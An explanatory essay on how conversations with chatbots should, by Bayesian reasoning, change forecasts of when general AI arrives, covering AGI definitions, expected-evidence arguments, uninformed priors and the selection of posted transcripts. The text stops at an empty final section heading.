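# Revising Forecasts of General AI from the Behaviour of Chatbots

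## What is observed, what is forecast, and the steps between them

A chatbot is a computer system that converses with people in text or speech. General AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual tasks at a human level, though definitions differ on where the line falls. Many people have used a chatbot, and some use that experience to revise their forecast of when general AI will arrive. They expect it sooner after a run of good answers and later after a silly mistake. This reasoning involves several steps, though it feels like one, and the steps rest on different evidence.

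Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, described one such encounter in unusual detail. In 2022 he challenged OpenAI, the company that develops the GPT language models, to produce a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without training for the questions on the test. He expected this to take the company two or three years, as GeekWire reported, but OpenAI came back within months. In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, reprinted by the human-resources association SHRM, Gates describes watching "in awe" as the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the result the highest possible score. The model was then asked, "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought its reply was probably better than most of the people in the room could have given.

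His forecast was more reserved than his reaction. Weaknesses such as poor abstract reasoning would be largely fixed in less than two years, he wrote in March 2023. But software that could learn any task or subject, with no practical limit on its memory or speed, might be a decade away or even "a century", as Fortune (2023) reported, and he did not think the recent breakthroughs had brought it substantially nearer. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he was warning that concerns people had once placed years off were showing up now. (That is a remark about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It does not give a new date for general AI.)

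### Four steps

Getting from the answer about the sick child to a date for general AI takes four inferences. The first is from the transcripts one has seen to how the system usually behaves. The second is from that behaviour to capacity, meaning what the system can do under suitable conditions. The third is from capacity in conversation to generality, which depends on how far skill at talking comes with skill at other things. The fourth is from present ability to a date.

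Sixty-six exam questions are a decent sample of how a model handles one biology exam, but the question about the father is a sample of one. Donald Knuth (2023), a computer scientist at Stanford, sampled more carefully. He wrote 20 questions before seeing any answers and had a graduate student put them to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The first asked what Knuth says to the physicist Stephen Wolfram about ChatGPT, and the second reversed the names. The replies were "dramatically different", and somebody who had seen only one of them would have formed a different picture of the system. A single transcript can also mislead a reader who does not know the subject. When asked how many chapters Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has, ChatGPT answered 51 and an epilogue, with a confident breakdown by part. Knuth thought it read like the best answer so far, until he compared it with the book, which has a prelude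 and 77 chapters.

A correct exam answer does not establish capacity, because the model may have worked out the biology or may have seen the question before. This is presumably why Gates ruled out training on the test. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall. In a school pupil, critical thinking about biology is a fair sign of critical thinking about other subjects, but whether a language model's ability generalizes in the same way has to be measured. Forecasting a date also requires knowing how much is still missing and how fast the gap is closing, neither of which can be learned from a conversation. Gates had a little evidence about speed, since a model passed the exam in months when he had expected it to take years, but his range for general AI still ran from ten years to a hundred.

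Each step can fail while the other three hold. A system might behave as well as its transcripts suggest, and have the capacity they suggest, yet be useless at anything except conversation. Or it might already be fairly general while progress is about to stall. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. Then all four hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The remaining 59 percent is the probability that the conversation fails to support the forecast, which may still be right for reasons that a chat can't reveal. A disappointed user who concludes that general AI must be far off relies on the same four steps, and any of them can fail.

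### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers take an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. (Formally, training minimises the sum of −log P over the text.) To generate writing, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model at this stage continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because questions often come in lists in its training text.

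Two further kinds of training turn this model into a chatbot. The first is supervised finetuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) have students do this as one stage of building a small chatbot. In the second, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Usually, developers train another model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This matters to anyone who draws conclusions from being impressed by a chatbot, because the training aimed partly at pleasing human readers. Developers of recent "reasoning" models add training on problems with checkable answers, mostly in formal subjects such as mathematics.

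A language model with the same parameters can behave very differently under different prompts, because its output depends on the text before it. That text includes the wording of the question, earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions that the operator adds out of the user's sight. Chance also affects the output, since the program usually samples among likely tokens. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which researchers had found that people beat language models at keeping verbs in agreement with their subjects across deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The amount of computation matters too, and a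 model that fails a problem when it must answer at once may solve it if it can first write out intermediate steps. So "ChatGPT can't do this" usually means that one model failed in one attempt, with a particular prompt and limit on computation.

### Performance and capacity

This is why the literature separates performance from capacity, which most authors call "competence". Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They give the examples of a student who cheats on a test and gets a good mark without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but panics and fails. A chatbot that reproduces a solution from its training text is like the student who cheats. A model that fails at nested clauses because it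 wasn't given a few examples is more like the student who panics.

The phrase "ideal conditions" is ambiguous. A person who cannot multiply two long numbers mentally can often do it with pen and paper, and we don't call the paper cheating. Language models count unreliably when they have to answer directly, and do better when they can run a short program. Whether the program should count depends on the question. It is outside help if we want to know what the bare model has learned, but it would make no sense to leave it out when judging what an office could do with the whole system next year. Anyone making a claim about capacity should therefore state the conditions they assume.

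### Which general AI?

General AI is no better defined than the chatbot behaviour used to forecast it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits human cognition into ten components, worth 10 percent each, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. It excludes physical skills and specialised economic know-how. On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. An ordinary conversation draws mostly on the components where GPT-5 did best, so a user would have little chance of noticing the memory problem in twenty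 minutes of chat.

OpenAI's charter sets a different standard: systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. This includes the professional know-how that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" is a harder standard still, since it must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects these and several other definitions. Language models drafted most of the report's text and the researchers checked it. Gates's version, with no practical limits on memory or speed, is in some respects more demanding than any of the definitions in the report, since no human would meet it.

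The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from wording rather than a difference in difficulty, because rephrasing the question under a single definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasting sites try to define the target precisely. Metaculus, where members of the public submit predictions, requires a single system, not a bundle of specialised programs, to meet every criterion on a list.

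Others doubt that there is one threshold to cross. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme for sorting systems into "narrow" and "general". They proposed five levels, the highest of which covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. A yes-or-no threshold also leads to disputes that evidence cannot settle. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. The same thing is happening with today's models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records speculation that some of them have already reached a kind of AGI. Two people can read a transcript the same way, agree on every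 step that follows, and still predict dates a generation apart because they are forecasting different things.

### From Turing's game to agents

The idea of judging machines by their conversation goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges questions and answers with a person and a machine, both hidden in another room, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* stresses that he considered successful conversation good grounds for supposing intelligence, but did not claim that intelligence requires it. In the terms used above, that is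 an argument from behaviour to capacity. He could not have based his date on the behaviour of chatbots, because none existed in 1950.

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, a program that exchanged messages with a user through an electronic typewriter and took on different roles according to a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made it resemble a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ELIZA was quite unintelligent, yet ordinary observers could take it for intelligent for extended periods. Weizenbaum expected the effect to wear off once somebody explained the program. *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* reprints a passage in which he has the observer conclude "I could have written that" after such an explanation.

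Not everyone who used ELIZA was fooled by it. In 1968 Knuth's father, who was about to travel to Japan and wanted to take a photograph without shadows, asked it where and when the sun would be directly overhead there on July 4. It replied "Why do you ask?", and he was very disappointed. Knuth put the question to ChatGPT 55 years later and got a latitude, a longitude, a time of day and a city, Kagoshima. One of his correspondents pointed out that this was wrong, because the sun is never directly overhead that far north. ChatGPT's answer was far more impressive than ELIZA's, but it would have been no more useful to his father.

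OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, between those two conversations. It could write passable fiction, press releases and computer code, and the philosopher David Chalmers speculated that it suggested "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, so many people now had first-hand impressions about a question that had mostly occupied specialists.

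By 2026 much of the evidence comes from agents rather than conversation. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", code that builds the prompts, runs tools such as programs and web searches, and feeds the results back to the model in a loop. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes an agent's work on a problem that had occupied Knuth for several weeks. The task was to split the arrows of a certain network of m³ points into three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once, for every m above 2. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour and 31 rounds of exploration, most of them dead ends, it produced a program that worked for the odd values it had tried. Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth supplied the proof. Knuth, whose 2023 letter had put the machines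 of the day at "0.01% intelligent (say)", wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

A program that finds the routes is much easier to check than a paragraph about chapter counts, because anyone can run it. But it is just as hard as before to infer usual behaviour from one session. Stappers had to restart Claude after random errors and remind it repeatedly to document its progress. When he asked it to go on to even values of m, it got stuck, and in the end it could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly. Within days, another of Knuth's friends got a working program for even values from 8 upwards from one of OpenAI's models.

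## How one observation changes a probability

Knuth did not quantify how much his opinions should change. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the revised probability of a claim, given three numbers: how probable the claim seemed beforehand, how probable the observation was if the claim is true, and how probable it was if the claim is false. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman.

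### Bayes' rule

Take the claim that general AI will arrive within ten years, and a woman who gives it a probability of 30 percent. This is her prior. She is about to try a new chatbot. If the claim is true, she thinks, the conversation will be fluent with probability 0.95, and if it is false, with probability 0.6. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 30 percent becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With H for the claim, E for the observation, and a vertical bar for "given":

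P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a fluent conversation it is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Multiplying gives odds of 0.68, which is a probability of 40 percent, her posterior. If the conversation goes badly, the ratio is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, and she drops to 5 percent. A count of 1,000 imaginary cases gives the same answers:

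| | Fluent | Poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI within ten years | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| No general AI within ten years | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

General AI arrives in time in 285 of the 705 cases with a fluent conversation, or 40 percent, and in 15 of the 295 cases with a poor one, or 5 percent.

Most disagreements about what a chatbot shows are about the 0.6. Someone who believes that only a near-general intelligence could talk so well might use 0.1 instead, and the same conversation would then raise her probability to 80 percent. The two likelihoods cover all four steps from transcript to date, so doubt about any step is a reason to move them closer together, which brings their ratio closer to 1. They must also account for how the conversation reached her. If a friend picked it as the best of fifty, it would probably be fluent either way.

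People easily forget that a claim can be false in many ways. In *Update more slowly!*, a forecaster imagines a woman who says she is psychic, takes out a coin and correctly predicts heads three times running. Luck would produce three correct calls one time in eight, so an observer who compares only luck with psychic powers gets a ratio of 8 in favour of the powers. But it was her coin, and a coin with two heads would explain the result just as well. The forecaster argues that people go wrong by revising their beliefs before they have thought about what the evidence shows. Similarly, general AI might fail to arrive in ten years because AI stagnates altogether, or because chatbots become superb at conversation and little else. A fluent conversation is evidence against the first possibility but hardly any evidence against the second.

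### Being impressed

Suppose the woman has used chatbots for years and now expects a fluent conversation with probability 0.99 if general AI is near and 0.9 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and a fluent conversation raises her probability that general AI is near from 30 percent to 32 percent. She may still find the conversation marvellous, but that feeling depends on things like how well she writes herself and how long ago she last tried a chatbot, so it doesn't measure the likelihood ratio. If some feat had a 2 percent chance under both hypotheses, she should be astonished to see it but keep her probability at 30 percent. Gates's biology exam was better evidence, because OpenAI beat his forecast, which is more probable if progress is fast than if it is slow.

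Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about news in *Against learning from dramatic events*. He imagines somebody who gives equal weight to two theories, one that laboratory leaks have a 33 percent chance of causing a pandemic in any decade and another that the chance is 10 percent. Proof that COVID came from a laboratory would raise this person's estimate for the next decade from about 21 percent to 27.5 percent, and proof that it did not would lower the estimate to 20 percent. Alexander allows exceptions, including events that expose a flaw in one's model and events so improbable that a single case calls for a big revision. The first good chatbot, though not the fifth, was such an event for somebody who thought no machine would ever hold a conversation.

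She also can't count the same evidence repeatedly. If she multiplied her odds by the ratio of 1.58 for each of ten fluent conversations, she would go from 30 percent to 98 percent. The multiplication is valid only if the conversations are independent given whether the claim is true. They aren't, because after the first one she knows that the chatbot is fluent. The second will almost certainly go well whether or not general AI is near, so its ratio is close to 1.

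### Why the outcomes balance

Before the conversation, the woman has a 70.5 percent chance of ending at 40.4 percent and a 29.5 percent chance of ending at 5.1 percent. Weighted by those chances, the two results average exactly 30 percent. This is no accident of the numbers:

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

A rational forecaster cannot expect her probability to move, on average, in a known direction, because if she did, she should have changed it already. A good chance of a small move one way therefore has to balance a small chance of a large move the other way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on a statistics blog, summarizes it as "today's prior is our expectation for tomorrow's posterior".

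Yudkowsky opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their accusers. They took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. People make a milder form of this mistake with chatbots when they count a brilliant answer as a sign that general AI is near but dismiss a stupid one as an early fault. If stupid answers are equally likely whether or not general AI is near, then so are answers that are not stupid, because the probabilities under each hypothesis add up to one. Anyone who uses the ratio of 1.6 for a good conversation must also use 0.125 for a bad one.

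She still expects her probability to move towards the truth, but she doesn't know whether that means up or down. If general AI is less than ten years away, her posterior will average 38.7 percent, and if it isn't, 26.3 percent. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two rival hypotheses at even odds, where the probability of the true one rises on average from 50 to 60 percent and that of the false one falls from 50 to 40.

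There is also a limit on how much a forecast should move in total. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the researcher Thomas Kwa describes a probability that starts at 50 percent and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100, which takes 2,500 steps on average. More generally, for a prior p, the expected squared changes add up to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled, which is 0.21 for a prior of 30 percent. The conversation in the example has an expected squared change of about 0.026, an eighth of the total. That is a lot for one chat on a ten-year question, which suggests the invented likelihoods are too far apart. With likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.9, the share is about 2.5 percent.

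Kwa concludes that somebody following AI closely may well have reason to change their forecast by a percentage point in many weeks. A commenter replied that this depends on how the evidence arrives. If a danger is spread evenly over ten years and gives no warning, the typical weekly change is under a tenth of a point, with one huge jump if the disaster happens. Kwa and the commenter later agreed that both kinds of model are possible, and that nobody should aim to change their forecast every week.

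### Carlsmith on predictable updating

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the balancing rule to AI in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Around GPT-4, he had noticed that many people who had not worried about a catastrophe from AI began to worry after trying a new model. That makes sense for anyone the model surprised. But people who expect the next model to be better, and expect to be frightened when they see it, have reason to worry more now.

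His example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you are 80 percent sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, your probability of catastrophe will be 50 percent, and if not, 10 percent. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. Your estimate will probably rise by 8 points when the model appears, but it might fall by 32, and the two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

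Carlsmith is interested in a mistake people make when they forecast without really imagining the future model. For example, someone might guess that seeing a scary-smart GPT-6 would put her probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, so her overall estimate today is only 18 percent. Then the model arrives, as smart as she expected, and her estimate jumps to 50 percent. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the probability that developers would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Together, these implied that he would be about 92 percent confident that things would go well if such AI were built. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

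Carlsmith derives from the same rule that a forecaster should never see more than a 50 percent chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10 percent chance that it will grow tenfold. A 60 percent chance of going from 10 percent to 20 would alone contribute 12 points to the average of the possible later probabilities, which has to be 10. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so the remaining cases could not bring that average back down.

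Carlsmith writes about catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to any claim that will turn out true or false, including "general AI will exist by the end of 2036". A sceptic is inconsistent if he gives that claim a 2 percent probability but admits a 30 percent chance that the next chatbot will raise his estimate to 10 percent. That possibility alone implies a current probability of at least 3 percent (0.3 × 10 percent). He should raise his current estimate or explain why the chatbot would not raise it as far as 10 percent.

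"Within ten years" means a different deadline every year, so a forecaster has to fix a deadline before comparing old and new probabilities. For any fixed deadline, the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by the chance of each observation, then equals the old probability. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) illustrates this with an analyst who is unsure of a success rate, and whose beliefs form a dome-shaped curve centred on one half. She considers two future trials, in which the chances of no success, one success and two successes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each result would give her a different curve, but the average of the three curves, weighted by those chances, is exactly the curve she began with. The same is true of a curve showing beliefs about the year general AI will arrive.

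The median year, which surveys usually report, can drift in a predictable direction without the forecaster being irrational. Suppose somebody gives 60 percent to general AI arriving in 2035 and 40 percent to 2095, and is about to learn which is right. Her mean date is 2059. It has a 60 percent chance of falling by 24 years and a 40 percent chance of rising by 36, so its expected change is zero. Her median is 2035, and it can only stay there or rise.

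### The debate over "updating all the way"

Some people think the balancing rule requires more than it does. Yudkowsky once wrote on Facebook that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" while your own beliefs follow a random walk. Carlsmith cites a tweet by Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, advising people to "just update all the way, bro". On this view, if your probability has gone from 10 percent to 15 to 20, you should see where it is heading and move there immediately.

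Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that the rule constrains only the average of one's future probabilities. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance months before the French election of 2022. She thinks Macron will probably win, so she should think the next piece of news will probably be good for him. Good news might take her to 63 percent and bad news to 54. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average stays at 60 percent, yet several good weeks in a row will look like a steady climb. Deadlines have a similar effect. If an event could happen at any time before a given date, each day without it lowers its probability slightly, until either the event occurs and the probability jumps to 1 or the deadline passes.

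Lewis's rule of thumb is that the outcome you think most likely will probably come to seem even more likely. The conversation about general AI is an exception, because the woman thinks the claim is probably false and yet has a 70.5 percent chance of raising her probability for it. Carlsmith borrows another exception from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8 percent. You will probably see no sign after the first mile, and your probability of dying will then rise to 10 percent, though you will still expect to survive. Somebody who thinks that AI will keep improving for a while and then stop short of generality is in the same position, because for years each new chatbot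 will raise their probability of an outcome they don't expect.

The essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* accepts that you should sometimes make the whole revision at once, such as when a system overcomes a specific obstacle that was keeping your probability low. One commenter says Minerva, a language model that solved mathematics problems, set off nearly the last "trip wire" of this kind. Another points out that a steady trend in a forecast may come from counting the same evidence several times. For example, if acquaintances announce one after another that a chatbot has convinced them general AI is near, each announcement deserves a little weight. But if they all tried the same chatbot, the listener may already have revised too far and should lower the probability rather than raise it further.

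People may see others come round to their view even when nobody is being irrational or slow. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves that, under standard conditions, a person expects more informative evidence to bring somebody else's average belief closer to her own prior. Suppose Anne gives general AI within ten years a probability of 60 percent, Bob gives it 30 percent, and they agree on the likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.6. Anne expects the conversation to raise Bob's probability to 33.7 percent on average, while Bob expects it to lower Anne's to 54.3 percent on average.

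You need a track record over many questions to tell a forecaster who updates too slowly from a sound one. Lewis would check whether events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and whether people's later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than their first ones. Seeing the crowd move toward a person's forecast is a poor substitute. He imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90 percent and one person says 99. Nine of the ten events happen, so this person looks ahead of the crowd nine times. Yet her Brier score, a standard measure of squared error where lower is better, is 0.196, while the crowd's is 0.180. He guesses that weak forecasters more often overreact to recent news than respond too slowly.

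### Learning from contact

The balancing rule assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, which nobody has done. She may know that language models improve every year but not have thought about what that implies until she talks to one. The conversation gives her little new information, but it can change her forecast by prompting her to do reasoning she had skipped.

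In 2023 Carlsmith read a paper in which researchers put 25 artificial agents into a simulated town, where they planned a Valentine's Day party. Afterwards he felt more inclined to believe that our world is a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he had not doubted it. He counts that as a failure of his gut. In general, though, he trusts someone who has encountered a system over someone who has only imagined it, much as he would trust a soldier to know what a casualty is.

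Carlsmith doesn't think close contact always improves judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying will give a much higher probability of a crash once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't adopt that figure in advance. A user can tell these cases apart by writing down, before trying a new chatbot, what she expects it to do and what forecast she would then make. If it does what she wrote and her forecast still jumps, either the old forecast was wrong or the new one is. Carlsmith advises anyone who finds that the old one was wrong to say "oops" and change it, however inconsistent this makes them look. He notes that earlier probabilities were usually rough guesses, made without a worked-out plan for revising them.

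### Where a prior can come from

Bayes' rule needs a prior. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to construct one from very little information. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Since then this person has heard only how much time, labour and computation the field has used, and that it has not yet produced general AI. Davidson defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to general AI by the end of 2036.

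Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). The 64 years of failure to 2020 therefore give a probability of 1/66 for the following year and about 20 percent for success by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99 percent.

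His repair is to let the starting values vary:

P(success in the next trial) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the probability of success on the first trial, and α, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has γ = 2 and α = 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) shows that 100 failures lower an initial estimate of 1/100 to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson sets the first-trial probability by looking at how long other ambitious research goals took and how often technology has transformed society. He settles on 1/300 but admits that the arguments for it are fairly weak.

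With one virtual success, this gives a 4 percent probability of general AI by 2036. The probability is 8 percent if a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the research done so far, and 15 percent if it is a 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest system. Davidson's weighted average, which includes a 10 percent initial chance that general AI is impossible, is 8 percent, and other inputs he finds plausible give results from 1 to 18 percent. In the calendar-year version, the probability falls as the deadline approaches without general AI. At the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures with ten years left, and the probability will be 2.6 percent instead of 4.

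A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong calls the method useless, because there was no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability to give it. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real. The formula amounts to a long-tailed spread of probabilities over how much effort general AI will take, and one can ask directly whether it is reasonable. This answers the objection about trials, but the result still depends mostly on the 1/300, which is a judgement.

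Davidson deliberately leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, and offers his figure as a starting point for adding such evidence. From a prior of 8 percent, the fluent conversation in the example raises the probability to 12 percent, and the bad one lowers it to 1 percent. Moving from 8 percent to the woman's 30 percent requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5. If some of that evidence came from chatbots she had already used, her prior includes some of what she could learn from the new conversation.

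## How the conversations people see are selected

Most people who revise their forecasts have had some conversations with chatbots themselves, but have read many more that somebody else chose to post. When they read a posted conversation, the event they observe is somebody showing it to them, which can have a very different likelihood ratio from the event of the chatbot producing it.

The standard illustration is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door, shows a goat and offers a switch. If the host knows where the prize is and always reveals a goat, switching wins two times in three. If he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching wins half the time, even though the contestant sees the same thing. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) trace the usual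 mistake to the "naive space", which lists where the prize might be but leaves out the host's rule for opening doors. Bayes' rule gives the right answer once the calculation includes how the host chooses a door. With chatbots, the selection rule is whatever determines which conversations reach the reader.

### The best of ten

Suppose a conversation impresses people with probability 0.5 if the system has a certain capacity, and 0.2 if it lacks it. (These numbers are invented.) A conversation taken at random, if it impresses, has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Now suppose somebody holds n conversations and shows only the best. It will impress unless all n were poor, so the ratio is

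[1 − (1 − 0.5)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ]

For n = 10 this is 0.999/0.893, or about 1.1. The table gives the other cases.

| What the reader sees | Probability with the capacity | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random conversation, impressive | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The best of ten, impressive | 0.999 | 0.893 | 1.1 |
| The best of ten, poor | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.009 |
| The worst of ten, poor | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0.999 |
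| The worst of ten, impressive | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | about 9,500 |
| All ten, seven of them impressive | 0.117 | 0.0008 | 149 |

A reader who began at 50 percent would move to 71 percent after reading the random conversation, but only to 53 percent after reading the best of ten. Reading the full record would move her above 99 percent, even though three of its conversations were failures.

A good conversation that someone shares is weaker evidence when it was selected from many. If a friend has had exactly one conversation, and would have mentioned it only if it was good, then hearing about it still has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 (and her silence has a ratio of 0.625). With millions of users, somebody will always have a good conversation to post, so seeing one is little evidence.

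A success that luck is unlikely to produce is better evidence after selection. If a system with the capacity would succeed half the time and a system without it one time in a thousand, a single success has a likelihood ratio of 500, and a success picked as the best of ten attempts still has a ratio of about 100. This is a reason to give more weight to the program that Claude found for Knuth's routes, which worked for every odd value that Stappers tried, than to a charming paragraph.

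The ratio of 149 assumes that the ten conversations are independent, given whether the system has the capacity. Suppose instead that they all concern one topic, and that the system impresses the tester in 80 percent of conversations on topics it handles well and 10 percent on other topics. A system with the capacity handles four topics in seven well, and a system without it handles one in seven well. The chance that a single conversation impresses the tester is still 0.5 with the capacity and 0.2 without it. But seven successes in ten are now evidence of little more than that the tester chose a topic the system handles well, so the ratio falls to 4. Another hundred conversations on the same topic would leave it at 4. Seven successes in ten conversations, each on an unrelated topic, would bring it back to about 149.

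Readers seldom know how a conversation was selected. Grünwald and Halpern concede that the probabilities needed are often unclear, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for revising beliefs when the mechanism behind an observation is unknown. A simple approach is to average over the possibilities. If the poster is equally likely to have taken a conversation at random or picked the best of ten, the two likelihoods become 0.75 and 0.55, a ratio of about 1.4. A 50% chance of cherry-picking therefore removes most of a good transcript's value as evidence.

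### Highlights and failures

When OpenAI published sample texts from its model GPT-2 in 2019, it said that getting a good one took "a few tries". About half the samples were reasonable on topics that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical topics. OpenAI labelled one sample, a news story about unicorns, "10 tries", so readers could take into account that it was the best of ten. People who post a chatbot's brilliant answer on social media rarely say how many tries it took.

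In the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He may say only true things but can leave things out. Given enough signs to choose from, he will always find some in the box's favour, so a buyer who revises her belief after each one will end up believing whatever he wants her to. A comment on the essay adds that a weak case from such a person is evidence against his claim, since he would have made a better one if he could. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point with a statistical model, in which an argument that points somewhat below a person's current estimate can rationally raise it once she allows for the arguments she wasn't shown. In the table, the ratio for a poor best-of-ten is 0.009, so an enthusiast whose best example is mediocre has given a strong reason for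 doubt.

Critics who collect failures do the opposite and pick the worst conversations. The worst of ten conversations will almost certainly be poor whether or not the system has the capacity, so a silly answer chosen for its silliness has a ratio of 0.999. This makes GPT-3's answers to critics' nonsense questions hard to weigh unless we know how many questions the critics tried. But if a determined critic holds ten conversations and the worst thing he can find is still quite good, that is better evidence of capacity than anything an enthusiast could post. People have collected both brilliant answers and blunders from every popular chatbot, and the two kinds of collection don't contradict each other.

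### Transcripts that editors assemble

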